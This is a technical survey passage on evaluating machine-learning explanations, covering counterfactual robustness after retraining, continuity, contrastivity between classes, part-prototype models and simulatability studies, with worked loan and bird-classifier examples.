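Whether an explanation carries over between models matters to the person who receives it. In the bachelor's thesis *Evaluating Counterfactual Robustness Across Independently Trained Predictive Models*, Emekçi (2026) trained five models on the same hospital data with the same settings, changing only the random seed. Only 65% of the counterfactuals from DiCE carried over from one model to another, and the features they changed had an overlap of 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some of the difference in features may come from DiCE's own search rather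 than from the models.

### Counterfactuals after retraining

Suppose the bank retrains its model and the constant in the loan formula moves from −1.5 to −1.6. Meanwhile, the applicant with one missed payment has raised her income from 30 to 46, the level given in her counterfactual. Her score is now 2.3 − 0.8 − 1.6 = −0.1, and the bank refuses her again, because the new model requires an income of 48. The counterfactual was correct for the old model, but she expected it to still hold when she reapplied.

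The nearest counterfactual is especially fragile because it lies just across the decision boundary, so a small shift of the boundary can invalidate it. In *Formalising the Robustness of Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Networks*, Jiang, Leofante and colleagues (2023) developed a test for this fragility. A counterfactual is Δ-robust if it stays valid whenever no model parameter changes by more than a fixed amount. The test replaces each parameter with an interval and calculates the lowest score the model could give the counterfactual.

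If each number in the loan formula can move by up to 0.01, the weight of income lies between 0.04 and 0.06. With an income of 46 and one missed payment, the lowest possible score is

0.04 × 46 − 0.81 − 1.51 = −0.48

so the counterfactual fails. An income of 58 raises the lowest score to exactly 0 and passes. The guarantee therefore increases the raise she needs from 16 to 28. All the existing methods that the paper analysed had serious deficiencies by this test.

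Jiang, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Robust and Plausible Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Networks via Robust Optimisation*, try to keep that cost down and also produce realistic counterfactuals. Their method, PROPLACE, works as follows:

1. It finds the training examples nearest to the applicant that pass the interval test.
2. It limits the search to the region between those examples and the applicant.
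3. It finds the closest point in that region that the current model accepts.
4. It looks for the permitted change to the model that gives this point the lowest score. If the changed model rejects the point, PROPLACE adds that model to a list and searches for the closest point that every model on the list accepts.
5. It repeats step 4 until even the worst permitted change leaves the point valid.

If only income can change in the loan example, the first candidate is an income of 46, which the worst model scores at −0.48. The search stops at the next candidate, 58. In a comparison with six other methods on four datasets, PROPLACE had the best robustness and plausibility, and its counterfactuals were closer to the original inputs than those of the other highly robust methods.

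The interval test is slow for large networks. *Rigorous Probabilistic Guarantees for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2024) proves that deciding whether a counterfactual fails this test is NP-complete. It proposes a faster method, APΔS, which tests a random sample of changed models and gives a probabilistic guarantee instead of a certain one. If more than 0.5% of all permitted changes would invalidate a counterfactual, the chance that it remains valid under 1,378 randomly chosen changes is below 0.1% (0.995^1378 ≈ 0.001).

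Both tests assume that retraining changes each parameter only slightly. Hamman, Noorani and colleagues (2023) object in *Robust Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Networks With Probabilistic Guarantees* that a network's parameters can change greatly while its predictions hardly change. For example, swapping two units inside a network, along with their connections, changes many parameters but no outputs.

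Other methods therefore use the model's behaviour. RobX, from *Robust Counterfactual Explanations for Tree-Based Ensembles* (2022), makes many slightly altered copies of a counterfactual and runs the current model on them. It moves the counterfactual towards a real example until the copies' scores for the target class are high on average and vary little. Hamman and colleagues developed a similar measure for neural networks. In one of their experiments, raising the required stability from 0.5 to 0.9 increased the share of counterfactuals that stayed valid after the model changed from 67% to 90%. The average distance between the counterfactuals and the original inputs also rose, from 2.33 to 3.30.

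A more direct approach is to retrain the model many times and check which points the new models put in the target class. *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) searches for a nearby, plausible point that at least a chosen share of such models put in that class. BetaRCE also samples retrained models, and uses them to estimate a lower bound on the probability that a counterfactual will stay in the target class after retraining.

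### What robustness costs

Each research group tested its method on the kind of model change it was designed for, so the published scores are hard to compare. *RobustX* (Jiang, Marzari and colleagues, 2025) collects several methods in one software library because researchers lacked standard tools for comparing them. Kostrzewa and Zięba (*Robust to Which Model Change?*, 2026) then ran six robust methods and two ordinary ones on the same data. They trained five neural networks for each of four datasets and made 200 changed versions of each network, covering eight kinds of change such as new training data, a new random start or a different architecture.

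The table shows the share of initially valid counterfactuals that stayed valid, averaged over all eight kinds of change, and their average distance from the original input. HELOC is a consumer credit dataset. RNCE uses the interval test. The two RobX rows differ only in how much stability is required.

| Method | HELOC, survived | HELOC, distance | Breast cancer, survived | Breast cancer, distance |
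|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter's search | 52.1% | 0.44 | 67.8% | 1.16 |
| APΔS | 94.7% | 0.36 | 58.5% | 0.69 |
| Nearest real example | 83.1% | 0.86 | 94.8% | 1.55 |
| BetaRCE | 97.8% | 0.92 | 97.0% | 1.86 |
| RNCE | 99.2% | 0.95 | 98.5% | 1.57 |
| RobX, moderate | 100.0% | 0.96 | 99.9% | 1.92 |
| RobX, strict | 100.0% | 1.37 | 100.0% | 2.62 |

On HELOC, nearly half of the counterfactuals from Wachter's search failed after the model changed. The moderate version of RobX prevented almost all of these failures, but its counterfactuals were more than twice as far from the original input. The strict version increased the distance by another 43% with no measurable reduction in failures. Distance alone doesn't prevent failure, since the nearest real example was almost as far away as the moderate version's counterfactual but failed much more often.

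Whether a counterfactual survives also depends on how the model changes. On the breast cancer data, 94% of APΔS's counterfactuals survived small random changes to the parameters, but only 11% survived retraining from a new random start. Small parameter changes altered 0.95% of the networks' predictions on average, while retraining on a resampled dataset altered 4.9%. RNCE's counterfactuals survived retraining well in these experiments, but its guarantee covers only small parameter changes, so Kostrzewa and Zięba attribute this result to how they retrained the networks.

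A survival rate can also mislead because it counts only counterfactuals that were valid for the original network. On a wine quality dataset, 73% of the counterfactuals from a method called ROAR-LIME were valid for the original network. Of those, 93% survived the change, so only 68% of requests led to a counterfactual that worked both before and after it.

A bank may also have many equally accurate models to choose from before it deploys one. Jabbari (2026), in *Optimizing Recourse Under Predictive Multiplicity*, measured how much harder it is for an applicant to satisfy all of them than just one. He used 24 linear models of a German credit dataset and limited each applicant's total change to a distance of 2, in units of standard deviation. On average across the models, 92.5% of applicants could get a favourable decision. For 64.4%, every model had some change that worked, and for 57.2% a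 single change worked for all 24. Most of the drop from 92.5% to 57.2% therefore came from applicants who had no workable change for at least one model, and only 7.2 percentage points came from requiring a shared change. With a limit of 5, Jabbari's method found a shared change for 99.7% of applicants.

A counterfactual that works for every model in a set may not work for models outside it. When Jabbari searched for the smallest change that 12 neural networks would all accept, all 50 new networks accepted it in at most 2% of cases. The smallest shared change puts the applicant right at the boundary of the strictest network, and an ordinary counterfactual has the same weakness with a single model.

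The extra distance is wasted if the model doesn't change before the applicant reapplies. A bank could avoid the trade-off by promising to honour an old counterfactual for a fixed period, at the risk of granting some loans that its new model would refuse.

### Measuring continuity

A common measure of continuity compares how much the explanation changes with how much the input changes:

*L*(*x*) = max ‖*e*(*x*) − *e*(*z*)‖ / ‖*x* − *z*‖

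Here *e*(*x*) is the explanation of the model's output for *x*, and the maximum is over inputs *z* close to *x* that the model treats in nearly the same way. A function for which this ratio never exceeds a fixed number is called Lipschitz continuous. A small *L* means that neighbouring inputs get similar explanations.

Feature importance for the loan formula does well on continuity. Compared with an average income of 40, an income of 30 contributes −0.50 to the score and an income of 31 contributes −0.45. The explanation changes by 0.05 for every change of 1 in income, whatever the starting income.

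Counterfactuals for the same formula score badly on continuity. If the income spread is 10 and two applicants have each missed one payment, the closest counterfactual for the applicant with an income of 37 is a raise of 9, at a distance of 0.9. The applicant with an income of 35 would need a raise of 11, so removing the missed payment is closer. The applicants are 0.2 apart on the scaled measure, but the changes in their counterfactuals are 1.9 apart, a ratio of 9.5. For incomes of 35.9 and 36.1 the ratio is 99.5, and it grows without limit as the incomes approach 36 from opposite sides.

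Comparing the explanations for two similar inputs makes sense only where the model's output hardly changes. If two applicants have each missed one payment, the bank refuses the one with an income of 45 and grants a loan to the one with an income of 47, so their explanations should differ. Nauta and colleagues cite work by Nie and colleagues showing that researchers should check the model's output before they compare explanations. Even within a class, a classifier's score may rise steeply between two neighbours, and a correct explanation may have to change as steeply. Penalising that change would favour a smoother but less correct explanation, and a method that gives everyone the same explanation would get the best possible continuity score.

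Nauta and colleagues also describe a test for explanations that make predictions, such as rules. The researcher applies the explanation of one input to a slightly different input and checks whether it predicts the model's output there, rather than comparing two explanations.

### Similar applicants, different advice

Artelt, Vaquet and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Robustness of Counterfactual Explanations*, argue that a lack of continuity can be unfair. Two applicants with similar finances might both be refused, but one might need only a small raise to be accepted while the other needs a large raise and several other changes. Artelt and colleagues measure this risk by adding small random changes to an input, finding a new counterfactual each time, and averaging the distances between the new counterfactuals and the original one.

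They also prove a limit on how far apart the nearest counterfactuals of two inputs can be. If the inputs are at most *ε* apart and the first is at a distance *D* from its counterfactual, then the counterfactuals are at most 2*ε* + 2*D* apart. The first input's counterfactual also works for the second input, at a distance of at most *ε* + *D*, so the second input's nearest counterfactual is no further away than that. Going from one counterfactual to the other through the two inputs then takes at most *D* + *ε* + (*ε* + *D*). In the loan example, with incomes of 35 and 37, the limit is 2.2 if the higher income is the first input, and the two counterfactuals are 2.1 apart. People far from the decision boundary have a larger *D*, so they can get more varied advice.

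The measure can overstate instability because it compares the counterfactuals and not the changes they recommend. The nearest counterfactual of a linear classifier always lies straight across the boundary, so everyone in the refused class is advised to move in the same direction, and only the amount differs. Yet Artelt and colleagues prove that, for a linear classifier with *n* features and standard random noise, the average squared distance between the counterfactuals is *n* − 1. With 20 features it is 19, which makes the explanations look very unstable, although the distance mostly reflects differences between the applicants.

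Artelt and colleagues found evidence that plausible counterfactuals are more stable than the closest ones, and they recommend using them for this reason.

A developer can also exploit the instability. Slack and colleagues showed in 2021 that a gradient search for counterfactuals may find a very different one after a tiny change to its starting input. They trained models for which the usual counterfactuals seemed equally demanding for two groups of people, but a slight change to the input produced much easier ones for a favoured group. An auditor who looked only at the unaltered inputs would miss the difference. Checking validity wouldn't reveal it either, because the hard and the easy counterfactuals can both be valid. Repeating the search from slightly different inputs would make the manipulation harder to hide.

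### When jumps are unavoidable

Better software can't remove every jump in an explanation. In *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) prove that two reasonable requirements for explanations can conflict. Their theorem covers attribution methods, which give each input *x* one list of numbers, *φ*(*x*), with a number for every feature.

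One requirement is recourse sensitivity. If the person can reach a satisfactory outcome, the numbers must point towards one. In symbols, *φ*(*x*) = *α*(*y* − *x*), where *α* is any positive number and *y* is a satisfactory input within the person's reach. If there is no such input, *φ*(*x*) can be anything. The other requirement is that *φ* is continuous, so that it has no sudden jumps. The theorem has five premises:

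1. The person can move at most a distance *δ* from *x*, where *δ* is greater than zero.
2. The person can change any feature, or at most a fixed number of features, or can move only in certain directions.
3. The person's satisfaction depends only on the model's output before and after the change.
4. There is some change in the output that would satisfy the person, and keeping the original output would not.
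5. The possible inputs include a straight line longer than *δ* along which the person is free to move.

It follows that there is a continuous model for which no attribution method meets both requirements.

One feature is enough to show the idea of the proof. Let the model be *f*(*x*) = *x*², and suppose a person wants to raise the output by at least 1 and can change *x* by at most 2. Above *x* = 0.75, only an increase in *x* works. Below −0.75, only a decrease works. Between the two, either works. The explanation must therefore be positive above 0.75 and negative below −0.75, so if it is continuous, it must be zero somewhere in between. At that point it gives the person no direction, even though either direction would work.

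SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, is continuous and returns 2*x* for this model. At *x* = 0 it returns zero, so it does not help a person who could succeed by changing *x* in either direction.

The theorem applies to counterfactuals only if the method returns one counterfactual per input and *φ*(*x*) is the change *x*′ − *x*. The nearest counterfactual is always recourse sensitive, so for some models it must change abruptly between nearby inputs. Fokkema and colleagues describe a classifier that refuses everyone inside a circle and accepts everyone outside it. The nearest way out is to the left for someone just left of the centre and to the right for someone just right of it.

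The theorem does not apply to every model. The nearest counterfactual is unique and moves continuously with the input if the accepted region is convex (a straight line between any two accepted points stays inside it) and nothing else restricts the person's changes. Linear classifiers have a convex accepted region when their features can take any value. In the loan example, missed payments come in whole numbers, which splits the accepted region into separate lines and causes the jump at an income of 36.

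The theorem covers small changes to the input of a fixed model, which is what "robust" means in the paper's title. It doesn't rule out counterfactuals that stay valid after the model is retrained.

Fokkema and colleagues argue that jumps matter even though the inputs with more than one nearest counterfactual take up no volume in the space of inputs, because everyone close to such an input has a neighbour who would get very different advice. They think a method that has to choose should put recourse before continuity, and they suggest returning a set of options to avoid the choice. The applicants with incomes of 35 and 37 would then both learn that they could get the loan without the missed payment, or with a raise of 11 for the first and 9 for the second. The two sets are almost the same, but the explanation is longer.

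### Counterfactuals connected to real data

A counterfactual can also come from an isolated pocket of the target class. Suppose a neural network grants loans to people with high incomes and few missed payments. It also grants them in a small region around an income of 12 and seven missed payments, but only by accident, because its training data contained nobody like that. A counterfactual in this pocket is valid, but it reflects a quirk of the network.

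Laugel and colleagues proposed connectedness to exclude such cases, and Nauta and colleagues class it as a test of continuity. A counterfactual is connected if a continuous path joins it to a real training example of the target class without leaving the region that the classifier assigns to that class. A counterfactual in the pocket is not connected, because every path from it to a successful applicant passes through inputs that the network classifies as refusals.

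Connectedness concerns only what lies around the counterfactual, whereas FACE's route starts from the applicant. It also differs from plausibility, since a counterfactual can be close to real data but separated from it by a thin strip of the other class, or be connected to real data by a long path through empty space.

A disconnected counterfactual, like an implausible one, can still help a developer find faults. But an applicant shouldn't act on it, because the pocket it lies in may well disappear when the bank retrains the model.

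### Prototypes and small changes to an image

Part-prototype models also have a problem with continuity. Hoffmann and colleagues (2021) found that compression and invisible noise drastically reduced ProtoPNet's similarity scores. They concluded, according to Nauta and Seifert, that ProtoPNet's measure of similarity differs from human judgment.

ProtoPNet's similarity score is most sensitive to changes in distance when the match is close. In the hummingbird example, a red throat at a squared distance of 0.1 from its prototype has a similarity of 2.40. If compressing the image increased that distance to 1, the similarity would drop to 0.69, although the throat would look the same to a birdwatcher. If the other scores also fell, the predicted species might stay the same even though the explanation had changed.

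Sinhamahapatra and colleagues found a related weakness when they cropped or rotated test images. ProtoPNet matched the altered images to different prototypes, some of them from other classes, while ProtoTree's prototypes and path stayed the same. Rymarczyk and colleagues changed the brightness, colour and perspective of images and found that ProtoPNet's accuracy fell only slightly. This result is evidence only about the stability of the predictions, which can stay the same while the prototypes behind them change.

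Two remedies change how the model is trained. Data augmentation adds altered copies of the training images, such as compressed ones, so that the model learns to ignore the alterations. Adversarial training adds images with noise chosen to mislead the model as much as possible. Hoffmann and colleagues found that both made ProtoPNet's explanations more continuous but reduced its accuracy. PIP-Net is already trained on two altered views of each image, so compression and noise could be added to those alterations.

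A developer can make a post-hoc heatmap more stable by averaging the heatmaps for several noisy copies of the input, without changing the classifier. Making a part-prototype model's similarity scores more stable does change the classifier, so it can affect accuracy. Nauta and Seifert recommend training with the image variations that will occur in use. They also call for research into whether part-prototype models are more or less stable than ordinary neural networks.

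## Contrastivity: whether the explanation separates one class from another

Contrastivity is the degree to which the explanation of one class differs from the explanation of another. Suppose a birdwatching app labels a photograph "ruby-throated hummingbird" and gives the long, thin beak as the reason. The classifier may well use the beak, but the rufous hummingbird has the same beak, so the red throat, not the beak, explains the choice between the two species. Nauta and colleagues also include in contrastivity a requirement from earlier work that inputs from different populations should get dissimilar explanations.

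An explanation can separate two classes without being phrased as a contrast. For example, a heatmap that marks only the red throat separates the ruby-throated hummingbird from the rufous hummingbird, even though it doesn't show the rufous. Conversely, "it is a ruby-throated rather than a rufous hummingbird because of its long beak" has both a fact and a foil, but doesn't separate them because both species have long beaks.

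### Comparing explanations of two classes

To test target sensitivity, a researcher generates an explanation for each of two classes on the same input and measures how much the explanations differ. In the literature that Nauta and colleagues reviewed, researchers had run this test only on heatmaps.

Suppose a picture shows a duck and a chicken beside a pond, and each heatmap divides a total importance of 1 among four regions.

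| Heatmap | Pond | Duck | Chicken | Sky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A, "duck" | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Method A, "chicken" | 0 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Method B, either class | 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0 |

The absolute differences between method A's two heatmaps add up to 1.6, out of a possible 2. For method B they add up to 0, because it marks both birds whichever class it is explaining.

This distance has no correct value. Heatmaps for two species of hummingbird should overlap more than heatmaps for a duck and a fire engine. A method that produced random heatmaps would do well, because its heatmaps would differ between classes. The test can also fail a correct method. The bank's formula has a single score, so whatever counts towards "grant" counts equally against "refuse". Correct explanations of the two outcomes therefore differ only in sign, and they become identical if the software drops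 the signs.

### Methods that lose track of the class

Many heatmap methods start from the score of one class and pass it back through the network, layer by layer, to the pixels. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, proved that some of these methods become insensitive to the class they started from.

Several popular explanation methods, including Deep Taylor Decomposition and one version of Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP), multiply a list of relevance values by a matrix at each layer. These methods use the *z*⁺ rule, which counts only positive contributions, so their matrices contain no negative numbers.

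For example, suppose the list is (1, 0) for "cat" and (0, 1) for "dog", and every layer keeps two thirds of each value in place and moves one third to the other position. After one layer, the lists are (0.67, 0.33) and (0.33, 0.67). After five, they are (0.502, 0.498) and (0.498, 0.502), so they are almost identical.

The general proof treats the columns of the first matrix as arrows. None of them has a negative component, so they form a cone. Multiplying by another non-negative matrix produces mixtures of these arrows, which stay inside the cone, and the cone narrows with every layer. In the limit, the product of the matrices is a rank-1 matrix, **cγ**ᵀ. Multiplying it by any starting list **v** gives the fixed list **c** scaled by a single number, **γ**ᵀ**v**. The class can then change only the overall strength of the heatmap, and the software rescales the heatmap before displaying it.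 The theorem assumes that the matrices approach a limit in which no column is zero and no two columns are orthogonal.

Real networks have a limited number of layers, so the proof doesn't show how much information about the class remains. Sixt and colleagues measured this on 200 photographs from ImageNet by comparing the heatmaps for the correct class and a random class. On the structural similarity index, where 1 means identical, the methods that converge scored very close to 1 and the others between 0.4 and 0.8.

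Of the eight methods with modified rules that Sixt and colleagues studied, only DeepLIFT passed. It lets positive and negative contributions affect each other, and when they removed this interaction, DeepLIFT converged too. The proof doesn't cover every method that failed. For example, Guided Backpropagation isn't a chain of matrix multiplications, and the evidence against PatternAttribution is partly experimental.

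Sixt and colleagues suggest that few people noticed the problem because the standard image collections show one object per picture. A heatmap that marks the only object looks right for any class. Some later methods subtract the heatmap for the other classes. This makes the result more sensitive to the class, but the values still converge in the layers below.

Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, dispute the cause of the insensitivity. They argue that these methods combine the weights of active neurons in a way that roughly reconstructs the input, and that random weights do this as well as trained ones. When they set most of the upper-layer weights to zero instead of randomising them, the heatmaps lost much of their content, so they conclude that the heatmaps do depend on the upper layers. However, removing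 so many weights may produce the zero or orthogonal columns that the theorem excludes, so this is weak evidence against Sixt and colleagues.

Zheng and colleagues propose reading such a heatmap as a picture of the information the network used, not as a score for each pixel. The heatmap could then still be useful, but not to someone who wants to know why the network answered "cat" rather than "dog". *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of such methods, still lists failed sanity checks as the typical fault of modified backpropagation rules.

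### Classes that are not in the picture

Wagner and colleagues, whom Nauta and colleagues cite, have a stricter requirement that the explanation of a class be empty if the input contains no evidence for that class. They test this by explaining the least likely class for each picture and counting how often the explanation is not empty. For a photograph of a duck, the heatmap for "fire engine" should be blank. Software that rescales every heatmap to the same range cannot produce a blank heatmap, because the largest value always appears bright, however small it was before rescaling.

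A picture can contain evidence for a class that is absent from it. If a classifier associates water with boats, a correct heatmap for "boat" on a picture of a duck in a pond marks the water. A test that expects a blank heatmap for absent classes would penalise this. Expecting a blank result doesn't suit counterfactuals either, because the less a picture resembles the target class, the more a counterfactual has to change it.

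### Guessing the class from the explanation

Target discriminativeness is how well a second model can identify the class from the explanation alone. Suppose a method explains in words why a classifier chose one of two hummingbird species. If the explanation is "red throat, green back" for one species and "rust-coloured back" for the other, a simple text classifier can learn to tell them apart. If it is "long, thin beak" for both, the text classifier can only guess. Kindermans and colleagues reverse the test by removing the explanation from the input and measuring how much of the target can still be recovered.

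A method can get a high score without explaining anything. One that drew a red dot in the corner of every ruby-throated hummingbird's heatmap and a blue dot for every rufous would score perfectly. Researchers usually score the second model against the true labels, though *f*'s own output is a better standard because an explanation concerns the class that *f* chose. When *f* mistakes a rufous for a ruby-throated hummingbird, a correct explanation points to "ruby-throated" and is marked wrong against the true label.

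Nauta and Seifert suggest running this test on part-prototype models by giving the prototypes' similarity scores to a linear classifier. This would reveal little about ProtoPNet, because its last step is already a linear classifier on those scores. They also suggest giving the image patches to a separate neural network, which is more informative because it tests what a viewer sees.

### Training on shuffled labels

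Adebayo and colleagues' data randomisation test checks whether an explanation depends on the relation between inputs and labels. The researcher shuffles the labels of the training pictures, so that one hummingbird might be labelled "duck" and the next "sparrow", and trains a new network until it has memorised them. This network can't do better than guessing on new pictures. The researcher then compares the new network's explanation of a test picture with the original network's.

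Suppose the original network recognises the ruby-throated hummingbird by its throat. If the heatmaps for both networks trace the bird's outline, the method is showing what is in the picture, not what distinguished the classes. Unlike the test with random weights, this test compares two trained networks, and it works on any kind of model.

Training a network on shuffled labels should change its heatmaps more than retraining it on the correct labels from a different random start does. A difference alone isn't enough to pass, because ordinary retraining can also change the heatmaps.

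### Are counterfactuals contrastive by construction?

Every counterfactual contrasts the predicted class with a target class, but it answers the person's question only if that target is their foil. When nobody has named a foil, the method has to choose one. Vandenhende, Mahajan and colleagues (2022), in *Making Heads or Tails*, choose the class that the classifier most often confuses with the predicted one. This is a sensible default for an experiment, but a person may confuse the predicted class with a different one.

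A counterfactual can also reach the right target through features that many classes share. Suppose a classifier gives a photograph scores of 5.0 for "sparrow", 4.5 for "rufous hummingbird" and 4.4 for "ruby-throated hummingbird". Lengthening the beak adds 1.0 to both hummingbird scores, so "rufous" now has the highest score, at 5.5 against 5.4 for "ruby-throated". This counterfactual is valid and explains why the classifier didn't label the bird a hummingbird, but it doesn't show what distinguishes a rufous from a ruby-throated. A researcher can detect this problem with a target sensitivity test, which involves requesting a counterfactual for each hummingbird and comparing the changes.

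### Swapping regions between two photographs

Goyal, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, provide figures for such a comparison. Their method explains why a classifier put one photograph, the query, in class *c* and not in class *c*′. It uses a second photograph, the distractor, that the classifier does put in *c*′:

1. The first part of the network turns each photograph into a grid of 7 by 7 cells, each holding a latent representation of one region.
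2. The method tries replacing each cell of the query with each cell of the distractor, which makes 49 × 49 = 2,401 possible swaps. The rest of the network computes the class probabilities for each one.
3. It keeps the swap that raises the probability of *c*′ the most.
4. It repeats the search, leaving out cells it has already used, until the predicted class is *c*′.

The explanation shows both photographs with the swapped regions marked. For example, it may mark the beaks of a crested auklet and a red-faced cormorant, meaning that the classifier would be more likely to label the auklet a cormorant if it had the cormorant's beak. The swaps take place in the latent representation, so the marked regions only approximate what the network exchanged. Choosing the best swap at each step doesn't guarantee the fewest swaps.

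On the CUB bird photographs, changing the classifier's prediction to *c*′ took an average of 7.4 swaps when *c*′ was a random species and 5.3 when it was a similar one. When Goyal and colleagues used a different distractor from the same class, the first swap replaced the same cell of the query 78% of the time. This fell to 42% when the new distractor came from another class. The explanation therefore depends on the foil, and an explanation for the wrong foil would often point to the wrong part of the bird.

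The swaps don't always make sense to a person. In one example, the method replaced a bird's head with another bird's long legs. Goyal and colleagues found that the swapped regions showed the same body part only 20% of the time, and Vandenhende and colleagues measured 8.3% for the same method on other pairs of species. The method Vandenhende and colleagues developed, which favours swaps between similar parts and searches several distractors at once, raised the 8.3% to 35.3% and reduced the average number of swaps from 5.5 to 3.9.

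Goyal and colleagues also tested whether these pairs of regions help people learn to tell birds apart. They recruited 26 graduate students in machine learning. In each session, a student practised on nine photographs of two species and then classified five more from memory. After a mistake in practice, one group saw the counterfactual regions, another saw a Grad-CAM heatmap, and a third learned only that the answer was wrong.

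| Feedback after a mistake | Accuracy in the test |
|---|---|
| Counterfactual regions | 78.77% |
| Grad-CAM heatmap | 74.29% |
| "Wrong" only | 71.09% |

The results favour counterfactuals but are weak evidence. Researchers usually require significance at the 95% confidence level, but the advantage over no explanation was significant only at 87%, and the advantage over Grad-CAM only at 51%. In a smaller study of nine people with no knowledge of machine learning, accuracy was 72.4% with counterfactuals and 61.7% without.

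Vandenhende and colleagues ran a larger study with 25 online workers and 155 pairs of species. They blurred everything in the practice photographs except the marked regions, so people could learn only from those. Accuracy was 76.7% with the regions from Goyal and colleagues' method and 80.5% with those from their own. On practice pictures chosen because their method matched body parts much better, accuracy was 64.3% with Goyal and colleagues' regions and 82.1% with theirs. Guessing between two species would give 50%, so the regions contained useful differences. But no group practised with whole photographs and no explanations, so the study doesn't show that people learn better with the explanations than without them.

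Both studies measured what people learned about birds. A correct explanation of a classifier that relied on water would have taught them badly.

### Matching prototypes to classes

Nauta and Seifert argue that part-prototype models are contrastive by design, because different classes result from different reasoning and therefore have different explanations. This holds for the complete explanation, but the few prototypes that a user sees may be the same for two classes, as in the penguin example.

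*Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models* (Sinhamahapatra, Heidemann and colleagues, 2022) tested whether people could match prototypes to classes. Fifteen people looked at sets of prototypes from ten classes of everyday objects and chose the class they thought each set belonged to. They were right 98% of the time with ProtoPNet and 55% with ProtoTree.

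The gap arises because the models assign prototypes differently. Each ProtoPNet prototype belongs to one class, whereas ProtoTree's classes share the nodes near the top of the tree, so most prototypes on a path may come from images of other classes. On the path to "snowmobile", the prototypes suggested an aeroplane until the last one, which showed snow.

The 55% is compatible with ProtoTree separating its classes. Each path to a class is a different sequence of present and absent parts, but the patches on it don't depict that class. The 98% is less impressive than it looks because some of ProtoPNet's prototypes showed the whole object. A person can recognize a snowmobile from a picture of one without learning how the classifier tells it from a motorcycle. People found only 27% of ProtoPNet's prototypes and 20% of ProtoTree's completely useful for identifying the class. In a later user study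 in *This Looks Like Those* (2023), people who saw ProtoPNet's explanations were 51.5% accurate, which was not significantly better than guessing.

Some researchers use "contrastivity" for differences between prototypes instead of between explanations. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller, 2025) measures how far apart prototypes lie in the latent space and how far apart their best matches are in the picture. Nauta and Seifert had recommended checking locations, since prototypes for a red beak and a long tail should match in different places. These measures detect duplicates, but they can penalise useful prototypes. For example, prototypes for a red throat and an orange throat match the same place on two birds, but the throat may be where the species differ.

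### Conflict with continuity

Contrastivity requires different classes to get different explanations, which conflicts near the decision boundary with continuity, the requirement that similar inputs get similar explanations. Suppose explanations may differ by at most *L* times the distance between two inputs, and explanations of different classes must differ by at least *c*. No explanation method can meet both requirements for two inputs on opposite sides of the boundary that are closer than *c*/*L*, and such inputs exist because points on opposite sides can be as close together as we like.

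The usual solution is to require continuity only where the classifier's output hardly changes. If invisible noise changes the output from "duck" to "chicken", the explanation should change too. Nauta and colleagues list such adversarial attacks among the tests of target sensitivity.

Checking only the class is not enough, because a picture with a 51% probability of "duck" is closer to one with 49% than to one with 99%, although the first and last are in the same class. It also matters which class the explanation is about. In the loan example, take two applicants with one missed payment each and incomes of 45.9 and 46.1. The bank refuses the first a loan and grants the second one. Compared with an average income of 40, income adds 0.295 to the first score and 0.305 to the second. These are almost identical as explanations of the score for "grant", as continuity requires, but they have opposite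 meanings as explanations of the two decisions, because income counts against the refusal and in favour of the loan.

The same is true of the counterfactuals. The first applicant needed 0.1 more income to get the loan, and the second would have lost it with slightly over 0.1 less. The altered incomes are almost the same, but the outcomes are opposite. A measure of contrastivity therefore has to compare the target classes as well as the altered inputs.

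## Whether explanations let people predict the model

An explanation can pass every test described so far and still leave a person unable to predict what the classifier will do next. Simulatability, which Nauta and Seifert call human-output-completeness, is how well someone who sees the explanations can predict the classifier's output. A person may be unable to recover a class from 2,000 similarity scores, even though a computer can.

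### Forward and counterfactual simulation

In forward simulation, a person receives an input *x* and an explanation, and predicts the model's output *f*(*x*). In counterfactual simulation, they receive *x*, the output *f*(*x*) and an explanation of that output, and predict *f*(*x*′) for a changed input *x*′.

The bank refused the applicant with an income of 30 and one missed payment, and explained that "an income of 46 would have been enough". Someone who reads this will correctly predict that the bank would grant her a loan at an income of 50. If she also had a second missed payment, the same reader would probably still predict "grant", but the bank would refuse because she would then need an income of 62. The reader's score therefore depends on which changes the researcher chooses.

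The score also depends on the formula. Let *a*₀ be the share of correct predictions without explanations and *a*₁ the share with them. Researchers report the difference *a*₁ − *a*₀, the ratio *a*₁/*a*₀, or the normalised gain (*a*₁ − *a*₀)/(1 − *a*₀), which is the share of the possible improvement that people achieved.

| Accuracy without and with explanations | Difference | Ratio | Normalised gain |
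|---|---|---|---|
| 60% to 70% | 10 points | 1.17 | 25% |
| 90% to 95% | 5 points | 1.06 | 50% |

The first explanation is better by the difference and the ratio, and the second by the normalised gain.

### Controls

People can predict a good classifier fairly well without any explanation, because they can often see the right answer themselves. A study therefore needs a baseline in which people see the same inputs and outputs but no explanations. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) reports that no earlier forward simulation study included this baseline.

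An explanation used in a prediction test must not reveal the classifier's answer. LIME, for example, fits a weighted sum to the classifier's outputs around one input, and its explanation includes a predicted probability. If that probability is 0.9 for "grant", a participant can read the answer from the explanation. Hase and Bansal avoid this in forward simulation by explaining one set of examples and testing people on another. In counterfactual simulation, they explain only the original input, and half of the changed inputs keep the original class, so repeating the first answer is no better than guessing.

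The test also needs inputs on which the classifier is wrong. Suppose the duck classifier relies entirely on water, and one participant has read a true explanation while another has read a false one.

| Picture | Classifier's answer | Prediction from "it uses the water" | Prediction from "it uses the beak" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duck on a pond | duck | duck | duck |
| Chicken on land | chicken | chicken | chicken |
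| Duck on land | chicken | chicken | duck |
| Chicken on a pond | duck | duck | chicken |

If 95 of 100 test pictures are of the first two kinds, the participant with the false explanation predicts 95% of the answers correctly. With equal numbers of all four kinds, the figure falls to 50%.

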